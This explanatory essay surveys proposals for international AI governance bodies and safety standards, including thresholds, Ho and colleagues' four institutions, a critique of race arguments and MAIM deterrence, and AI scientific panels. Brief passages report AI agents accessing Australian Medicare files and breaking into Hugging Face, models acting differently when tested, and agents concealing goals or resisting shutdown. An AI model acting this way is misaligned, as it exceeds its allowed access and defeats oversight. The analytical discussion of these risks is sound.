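# Proposals for global AI governance institutions and common international AI safety standards

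## What is a global AI safety standard, and what could an international institution do about it?

Global AI governance covers the rules, agreements and organisations through which states and companies try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Since 2023, researchers, companies, governments and the United Nations have proposed many new international bodies for this work, often focused on the safety of the most advanced systems. Such a body would set, check or enforce safety standards. A safety standard is a stated requirement for how developers build, test, secure or release an AI system, specific enough that an outsider can judge whether they complied. A universal standard is meant for every state. It could come about through a treaty, matching national laws, or a large market whose rules foreign companies follow in order to sell there.

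AI has no universal safety standard yet. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

### Which models would the rules cover?

Most of the safety proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that there is no single agreed definition of frontier AI, and existing definitions differ on borderline cases. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the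 art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes specialised models as well as general ones, and the agents and robots that run on them.

The boundary moves under any of these definitions, so a model can drop out of the category without changing, because newer models have overtaken it. This is awkward for anyone drafting a rule, because they need to tell a company in advance whether the rule applies.

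One solution is a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the literature on treaties, the term has a slightly different meaning. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines the threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation of the agreement becomes possible. Drafters can express it as total operations or as operations per second. The per-second version applies to the hardware a party owns, regardless of how the party has used it.

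The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers stricter rules. Companies have used these in their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets such levels in advance, and a model reaching one signals more risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Capability is closer than compute to what regulators worry about, but measuring it requires testing the model. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, which is much of the reason regulators have used compute as a stand-in.

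### One requirement, five forms

People in this field use "standard", "agreement" and "rules" loosely, which causes much confusion. The differences are easier to see by comparing the forms a single requirement can take, such as the requirement that someone independent of the developer test a frontier model before release.

As a **principle**, a global AI safety standard is a stated aim. Guterres told reporters at the same November summit, in Barbados, that countries needed credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems. A government can agree with that without deciding who does the testing, which models they test or what happens when a model does badly.

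A **political declaration** carries public signatures but creates no legal duty. At a meeting convened by the French president on 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed independent assessments meant to cover malicious use and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Their call did not itself make any test mandatory.

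A **technical standard** adds the detail that both of these leave out. For a pre-release test, it would specify which version of the model to examine, what tools and permissions the model has, and what kinds of attack the testers try. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write such standards for many industries. Lawyers class them as soft law, meaning guidance that people may well follow but that no court will enforce by itself. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is comparable. It includes testing before deployment but, as Libnanews' November 2026 article *AI* explains, it is a management tool and does not authorise sales. A technical standard usually becomes binding when a law or contract refers to it.

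A **national law** creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce within one territory, and EU law does this across all member states. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model fail. The duty falls on the provider, so this is not quite the same as independent testing. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems. From 2029, auditors must register with the state and submit a standard operating procedure that references applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST, but the laws do not oblige any developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. New York has set up a state programme in which university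 researchers test AI models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that they can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. Neither state has therefore required an independent test before release.

A **treaty** binds states, and it normally reaches companies only through what each state then does at home. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is typical. Many of its articles begin "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures", and each party chooses its own measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists testing requirements among the convention's contents. But the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that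 protect their national security. It also generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which is the stage when an independent pre-release test would take place. The exemption does not apply if the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

In a treaty, verification is how one party establishes that another is keeping the agreement, and enforcement is the response to a breach, such as loss of market access, sanctions or a halt to supplies. An agreement can have one without the other. Inspectors may document a violation that nobody punishes, or a treaty may threaten penalties for conduct that nobody can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten separate three components of an international AI agreement: the rules, an institution that resolves disputes and penalises violations, and the technical mechanisms for carrying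 out the agreement, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection.

### Why national rules might not be enough

The basic argument for going beyond national law is that models, harms and companies all cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a state may be unable to manage AI risks even inside its own territory, because people there can use foreign models and will be affected by misuse and accidents abroad. They added that states may regulate too little for fear of falling behind rivals.

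Two events of 2026, both described in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, illustrate the limits of national rules. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review later found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. The agent belonged to an American company and was still in testing, so an Australian rule about products on sale in Australia might not have covered it. In June, by contrast, a US government directive affected more people than it targeted. It required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

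None of this necessarily requires a new international organisation. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, distinguishes five approaches. States can rely on one jurisdiction's laws having effects in others, apply existing international law to AI as it stands, adapt existing organisations, create new institutions modelled on earlier ones, or invent institutions without precedent. The review, like most of the debate since 2023, is mainly about new institutions modelled on earlier ones.

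### Seven functions

The review uses "institution" broadly to include formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, as well as small treaty secretariats and informal clubs of states such as the G7. It sorts proposals into seven types by what the institution would do.

| Function | What the body would do | Existing example | One proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
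| Scientific consensus | Establish what experts know about an issue, without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Intergovernmental Panel on AI |
| Political consensus and norms | Give states a forum in which to agree on a response and on informal rules | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | International AI Organisation (a soft-law forum) |
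| Policy coordination | Align national rules, help states apply them or certify that they have | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International AI Organization (a certifier of states) |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stop dangerous development or spread through inspections, licences, bans or export controls | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International Artificial Intelligence Agency |
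| Stabilisation and emergency response | Give early warning, coordinate the response to incidents, keep relations between states steady | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| Joint research | Pool money, equipment and scientists in a shared project | European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) | Multilateral AGI Consortium |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Supply a technology to those who lack it, sometimes on conditions | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

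The names in the right-hand column don't reliably indicate what was proposed. Two proposals share the name International AI Organisation, with a one-letter difference in spelling. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a forum in a neutral country that would work through non-binding instruments. Trager and others proposed a body that would certify whether a state's regulation of AI meets international standards, with trade barriers against states that fail. The abbreviation IAIA can stand for Chesterman's agency in the table, a separate inspection agency that Guest proposed, or an agreement between militaries about incidents involving autonomous systems.

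The proposals also differ greatly in ambition. In 2018, France and Canada proposed an intergovernmental panel, which became the Global Partnership on AI. Miotti's consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, alongside a global moratorium on systems above a set compute threshold. Bremmer and Suleyman's stability board falls between the two. It would coordinate national regulators and could also censor uploads of highly dangerous models.

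A single organisation can fit more than one of the seven types. The reviewers cite the IAEA as an example of both policy coordination and enforcement, and its nuclear fuel bank as an example of distributing benefits. They also suggest several hybrids for AI, such as a regulator that also monitors and verifies.

Across the seven types, they counted 35 existing institutions that writers on AI commonly cite as examples, 24 more that seemed promising but that writers had rarely explored, and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. They judged that most of the 49 were vague and did not work out the specific attributes an institution would need. More proposals have appeared since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, describes a scheme by Belfield that combines domestic regulation indexed to compute, an agency modeled on the IAEA, an agreement on secure chips modeled on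 the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allies to build frontier AI. The paper says that international compute proposals are generally at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

### The four institutions of Ho and colleagues

Among the 49 is a set of four that later writers return to often. Ho and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, started from functions as well, but divided them differently. They listed eight. Four have to do with research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four are about rules, namely setting safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They then grouped the eight into institutions that seemed to hang together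 and had precedents:

- A **Commission on Frontier AI** would convene experts to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set international standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance, with ICAO and the IAEA among its precedents.
- A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would acquire or develop advanced systems and widen access to them, as a public-private partnership in the manner of Gavi.
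- An **AI Safety Project** would bring together leading researchers, computing power and access to companies' models for technical safety work on the scale of CERN.

The scheme does not cover all seven functions. The Law & AI reviewers place none of the four bodies under political consensus or emergency response. They discuss the Governance Organization under both policy coordination and enforcement, and the other three bodies under one function each. Ho and colleagues did not claim that their list was complete or that their grouping was the best. They also left open whether new or existing organisations should take on the roles, and they thought some of the four bodies could merge. For example, the Safety Project might do some of the synthesis as part of its own research, and gradually take over the Commission's role in building consensus.

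## What did Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside propose in 2023, and does their argument hold?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued that states need to coordinate on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* came out a few weeks before the paper by Ho and colleagues, which started from the jobs an international body might do. It was written for a general audience and sorts the dangers of advanced AI into four sources. Malicious use is when people deliberately cause harm with AI, for example by using it to help design a pathogen. An AI race is competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. Organisational risks are accidents inside the companies that build AI, such as a leaked model. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people can no longer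 control.

### The argument about races

The case for international rules rests mostly on the second source, starting with the military. AI systems can process battlefield information faster than people can, so a force that relies on them acts sooner than one that waits for human decisions. Its opponent then has to automate too, which speeds up the fighting and leaves people even less time to check anything. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could end in a "flash war", in which one side's system mistakes a malfunction for an attack and sets off automatic retaliation on both sides. They compare it to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another erased a trillion dollars in share value in minutes. Share prices recovered quickly, but the damage from a flash war might be permanent.

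Companies face a similar pressure. A developer that tests thoroughly releases later and may lose customers to one that doesn't. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's examples include the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in 25 months and whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions, and the two crashes that killed 346 people after Boeing had hurried to match a rival Airbus model. They chose these cases for their bad outcomes, so the cases are evidence that competition can undercut safety but little evidence of how often it does. Aircraft makers compete hard and flying is still very safe, partly because regulators hold all of them to the same rules, which supports the three authors' remedies.

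They add an evolutionary argument that the systems that spread will tend to be those that gain influence and resist being switched off, because developers copy and build on whichever systems do best. A company that selects for safer but less competitive systems loses ground to one that doesn't.

In each race, every party does what seems best for itself, and the result is worse for everyone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside conclude that failure to stop these races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity could not recover. They present this as their view, but they offer little support for ranking races above the other three sources of risk and give no probabilities for any of the four. They do describe how a race makes the other three worse. For instance, a company under pressure spends less on security, its model leaks, and a terrorist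 gets hold of it. But the same disaster could then count as a race, an organisational failure or malicious use, so the ranking depends partly on how disasters are classified.

### A 10% chance of extinction or a 99% chance of defeat

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside illustrate the military problem with a leader who can either give weapons more autonomy, with a 10% chance of losing control over them, or hold back, with a 99% chance of losing a war. They think a rational leader may accept the 10% risk, since people at war often see the conflict as a struggle for their existence.

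Whether building the weapon is the better choice depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Suppose that building it removes the chance of defeat, and let D be the badness of defeat and E the badness of extinction. The expected harm is 0.10 × E from building and 0.99 × D from holding back. Building is therefore worse only if extinction is more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

Now suppose a rival leader makes the same calculation, and each project carries an independent 10% risk. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. Neither leader chose a 19% risk, and a leader who holds back alone still faces the 10% risk from the other project.

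The assumption that building removes the chance of defeat also fails if the rival builds too. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, so each has a 50% chance of losing if both build or if neither does. A side that builds alone still avoids defeat, and a side that holds back alone still faces a 99% chance of it. Each leader then does better by building, whatever the other does, as long as extinction is less than 5 times as bad as defeat. Yet both would be better off if neither built, provided extinction is more than half as bad as defeat, which hardly anyone would deny. If extinction is more than 5.4 times as bad, neither has a reason to build.

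At these odds, the trap exists only for leaders who think extinction is fairly close to defeat in badness. The result also depends heavily on the numbers, which are hypothetical. In the original example, a leader who put the risk at 1% would need to think extinction 99 times as bad as defeat before holding back made sense. Two governments could agree on how bad extinction would be and still race because one estimated the risk to be lower.

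The example also begins with a 10% chance of losing control of weapons or leaking a pathogen, which *could* lead to extinction, but ends with a 10% chance of extinction itself. If only half of such failures killed everyone, the risk would be 5% and the threshold would double to 19.8.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's best evidence that leaders accept odds like these is President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. This is a single remark, about nuclear war rather than extinction, but it does suggest that governments will run very large risks when they fear being at a disadvantage.

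### The six suggestions

The chapter on races ends with six suggestions, four of which a government could mostly carry out at home. The first is **safety regulation**. If companies cannot sell a product without certain safety measures, they have a reason to develop those measures, and a cautious company no longer loses out to a careless one. Hendrycks and colleagues want regulators to act before a disaster and to employ their own independent staff, so they do not rely on large companies for expertise. They also want rules that reward companies for higher safety standards instead of better lawyers. The second, **data documentation**, would require companies to justify and report where their training data comes from and how they collect and maintain it. Hendrycks and colleagues say careless use of data adds to the frenzied pace of development, but the link to races between states seems weak.

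The third suggestion is **meaningful human oversight of AI decisions**, above all those involving nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states should keep making clear, at home and abroad, that a human must always decide whether to launch. This is the most concrete international commitment among the six, but outsiders would struggle to verify it. The fourth is **AI for cyberdefence**, such as better detection of intruders and abnormal software behaviour. Attacks become less tempting if they succeed less often. A state can do this without other states' agreement, though the authors concede elsewhere that AI may turn out to help attackers more than defenders.

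The fifth proposal, **international coordination**, gets three sentences. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside say it would let countries uphold high safety standards with less worry that others will undercut them. They list informal agreements, international standards and treaties as possible forms, covering the development, use and monitoring of AI, but do not choose between them. They say the most effective agreements would come with robust verification and enforcement. A summary on the Center for AI Safety's website is slightly firmer, calling verification and enforcement "key". Neither text explains how either would work.

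The sixth proposal, **public control of general-purpose AI**, is the most ambitious. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that direct public control "may eventually be necessary" because private companies may never take full account of the risks they impose on others. They give the example of nations working together on a single effort to develop advanced AI safely, as CERN brings physicists together to study particles, and say this would reduce the risk of an arms race.

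The comparison alone does not establish that last step. A joint laboratory ends a race only if the rivals join it and close or limit their own programmes, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside do not say that members would have to. Later proposals for a joint laboratory differ on this point. Public control does not guarantee safety either. In their chapter on organisational risks, they point out that Chernobyl was a state-run project without the pressure of international competition, and that a Soviet military facility released anthrax spores in 1979 through a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

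In their chapter on rogue AIs, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also propose that countries including the US, the UK and China set up a "symmetric international off-switch" to deactivate AI systems around the world if people were losing control of them. They note that this would require more transparency and monitoring, which would also help with other risks. The proposal is in some ways more specific than their suggestion on coordination, since they name countries and a purpose. But they don't say who could press the switch, or whether one government could do so over another's objection.

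### What about rivals who refuse?

The obvious objection is that a rival state may not go along. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside answer twelve common questions at the end of the paper, but none is about rival states. The closest is the last, on whether slowing AI down would require an invasive global surveillance regime. They reply that AI depends on high-end chips that governments can track "much like uranium", and that few actors can afford enough of them to build frontier systems. If that is right, a government could find out whether another was cheating on a limit, but this doesn't explain why the other government would agree to one.

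In the newsletter announcing the paper, the Center for AI Safety answered the refrain "if I don't build it, someone else will" with democratic governance of AI. This works well enough for companies, which are subject to a government, but it assumes an authority that does not exist above rival states.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside reply in the main text that a destructive arms race benefits nobody, so all actors would be rational to take steps to cooperate. This seems to conflict with their example, in which racing was rational for the leader. The two passages are consistent only if "cooperate" means entering an agreement that the other side will also keep, since holding back alone remains a bad choice for that leader. The whole argument therefore depends on verification and enforcement, which they discuss in only one sentence.

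Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside leave most of the institutional questions open. They do not say who would write the international standard, whether it would apply to models, companies or governments, or who would pay for the joint laboratory. They favour verification and enforcement but do not name an inspector or a penalty. Most importantly, they do not say what would happen to states that stay out, though by the logic of their own example a single capable outsider could put every member back in the position of the leader facing defeat. It would be unfair to expect a survey of all catastrophic AI risks to settle these matters, and they did not claim to have designed an institution. But anyone who cites the paper in support of a particular global body is adding a proposal that the paper does not make.

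### Is racing really the rational choice?

The strongest disagreement with the race argument comes from people who accept that a race is dangerous but think their country should try to win it, and from people who deny that racing is in anyone's interest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the second view but set out the first with some care. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Supporters of racing assume that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that others are already racing or soon will be. They can add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need them as research assistants, in which case a slowdown would also delay safety work. If this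 last point is right, slowing down would improve safety less than Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside assume in their 2023 paper.

On this view, rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with scores. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gets a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so both race and each gets 2.

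They think these scores are wrong. Winning may be worth less than 4, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the rest. Winning also carries several separate risks of catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or a comparable harm. For example, the winner might lose control of its own system, or a rival might start a war to stop it from winning. A government also has some influence over whether its rival races. They grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. In mid-2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun.

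What an institution would have to do depends on which scores are right. If racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, say 2.5 against 3, a side that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. It races only out of fear that the rival will. An institution could then do a lot just by verifying that both sides are holding back. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would want to race even if it knew the other had stopped, so the institution would also have to enforce the agreement.

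Defenders of the 2023 argument can fairly reply that leaders act on what they believe. A government convinced that AGI will bring total dominance may race even if it is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this, since their own scenario of preventive war requires only that states *believe* in a decisive advantage. Their argument is better read as a reason for governments not to race than as a prediction that they won't. It also does little damage to the 2023 paper, since they agree that racing sacrifices safety and cite that paper, among others, on this point.

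### From coordination to deterrence

In 2025, Hendrycks gave a different answer to the problem of rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They kept the old dilemma, now worded as "risk omnicide or lose", where omnicide means the death of everyone. They argued that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the same dangerous capabilities that are meant to trigger the pause, and that even a treaty would be toothless without verification. They also rejected a strategy in which a single project monopolises advanced AI, and described the joint laboratory modelled on CERN, which Hendrycks had suggested in 2023, as a less-cited variant of it.

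They instead describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and uses the system against them. They therefore have strong reason to stop the project, and they probably can. They could start by spying, then covertly degrade the training process, then openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the datacentre. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying. In the earlier example, the leader can no longer avoid defeat by building, because its rivals will stop the project before it can help.

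"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) says that it describes a situation that largely exists already, and it denies advocating attacks. But to keep that situation stable, it recommends that states agree on how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and get better at disabling a rival's project by cyberattack so that they need not resort to missiles. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site and report only whether it complied. The paper also keeps the 2023 proposal for an off-switch, as a joint means of shutting projects down.

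The authors propose deterrence for great powers and non-proliferation for terrorists and small pariah states, with AI chips controlled much like enriched uranium. Exporters would need licences that record where each high-end chip goes, officials would inspect sites in person, and the chips could report their rough location and stop working if moved to the wrong country. Companies would have to protect their models against theft and keep dangerous capabilities away from unvetted users. The authors take the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as precedents, rather than the more controlling Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority.

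The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, shows the clearest change since 2023. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warned that autonomous weapons could make war more likely, but *Superintelligence Strategy* calls adopting AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength. It also blurs the distinction it draws between keeping chips from terrorists and competing with China, since its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China.

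### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence might be one of the alternatives to racing, but MAIM could escalate into war. They list preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI among the catastrophic risks of racing, and such a war is close to the top of the escalation ladder that MAIM relies on for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that clear signals and a preference for cyberattacks would keep a conflict limited. But they also say that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the decision is left to the most nervous government. They recommend covert attacks partly because these are easy to mistake for ordinary bugs. Such an attack may delay a project, but if the victim thinks it was a bug, it is hard to see how it deters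 the next project.

The threat also weakens if states learn to protect their projects. The 2025 paper argues that they can't in practice, because an underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build, could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would remain vulnerable to hackers and insiders. That seems right for the very large facilities of 2025. The paper accepts that AI development may one day need less computing power and less centralisation, which would leave no single obvious target. In that case it would rely on AI-assisted inspections, which it calls speculative.

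Finally, sabotage slows development without ending it. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges this and says that the standoff should not last for decades. It expresses the hope that states will grow richer and less hostile, then develop superintelligence slowly under multilateral supervision and negotiate how to share the benefits. The strategy therefore ends by relying on an international institution again, to oversee the most dangerous project of all, and it leaves the supervisors as undefined as the 2023 paper left its inspectors.

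## Could a scientific panel bring states to agree on the risks?

Governments may race to develop AI partly because they disagree about how dangerous it is, and a scientific panel is meant to narrow that disagreement. It assesses the evidence so that governments can at least argue from the same facts, but it doesn't make rules or inspect anyone. According to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the UN's new AI panel at its first meeting in March 2026 that its work would replace rival claims with facts that everyone accepts, which governments could then use to reach "workable solutions". A panel could plausibly establish shared facts, but it is much less certain that governments would then agree on solutions. The best place to look for evidence on this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC),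 the usual model for such a body.

### How the IPCC gets governments to accept its findings

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published research but does none of its own. Its assessments follow an outline that member governments approve in advance. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers for one recent assessment.

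The authors write several drafts. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Governments accept the full report, which can run to well over a thousand pages, without editing its text. But their delegates meet the authors to go through the short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects.

This is an odd way to do science, but it has a political purpose. A government that has approved every sentence can't easily dismiss the result later as somebody else's opinion. The scientists are protected too, because any change must be consistent with the full report. Delegates can soften a sentence or get it dropped, but they can't replace it with a claim that contradicts the scientists' evidence.

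An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. He still sees value in long cycles because they leave room for extensive review. For AI, the delay would be hard to accept. An assessment begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would come out in late 2028 at the earliest.

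### The Commission on Frontier AI

Ho and colleagues modelled their proposed Commission on Frontier AI partly on the IPCC. They wanted it because experts disagreed sharply about advanced AI, including whether it could cause extinction, and because states may need to act on some dangers before anyone has seen them happen. But in 2023 there was relatively little research on those dangers to assess, so the Commission would have had to do some of the groundwork by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and perhaps writing a common conceptual framework, as the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity had done.

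Ho and colleagues also saw a problem with membership. Broad representation makes a panel more legitimate, but if states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, AI has no established discipline comparable to climate science to protect the panel from political interests. They had doubts about their own proposal, because a Commission that aimed at broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and the pace of AI might call for nimbler panels with less political authority. Governments have since created two bodies, both closer to those nimbler panels than to the IPCC.

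### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the first of the two at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is its second full edition and covers only what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but independent experts write the text and decide what goes in. According to the Australian government's page on the report, Australia's representative was a research director at its national science agency, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

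The 2026 edition, published in February, reported that capabilities had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, though leading systems still failed at some tasks that look simple. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release had also become less reliable, because models more often behaved differently when they could detect a test.

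The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded disagreement on two large questions. Some economists expected new jobs to make up for those lost to automation, while others expected employment and wages to fall considerably. Experts also differed widely on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, although the report judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities this would take. A government deciding whether to accept limits on its own AI projects most needs an answer to the second question, but the report could only describe the range of opinion.

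### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue where governments discuss its work. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026), two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

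The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee because of his role in managing a state-owned bank. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

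The panel cannot regulate anything, so the United States presumably objects to what other governments might do with the panel's findings. This objection matters most for the panel's prospects because American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world.

Those figures come from the panel's Preliminary Report of July 2026, which its members wrote in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Bengio co-chaired the work with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, would follow their instructions, and it saw growing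 evidence of cases where they had not. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. The co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, and that may be its main use for countries with no AI laboratory.

The panel also acknowledged that it could not say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks would raise productivity across economies, how much AI had increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a pandemic, or whether existing governance measures worked.

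In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first short brief on a single subject. That summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it thought current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they were doing, a more serious worry than the basic cybersecurity lapses the incident also exposed.

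### How the panels compare

| | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI (proposed) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau, from nominees of governments and observers | Left open | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
| Government sign-off | Line by line, on the summary | Possible, if it copied the IPCC | None | None |
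| Speed | Six to seven years per cycle | Left open | About a year between editions, with updates | Annual, with briefs in between |
| Access to company data | No special access; relies mainly on published research | None specified | No right of access | No right of access |

Both AI bodies can work much faster than the IPCC because governments do not have to approve their reports, but no government has committed itself to anything either body has written. The 117 countries that voted for the panel in the General Assembly were approving its members, months before it had any findings. Even the members have promised only broad agreement with the Preliminary Report, not support for every point in it.

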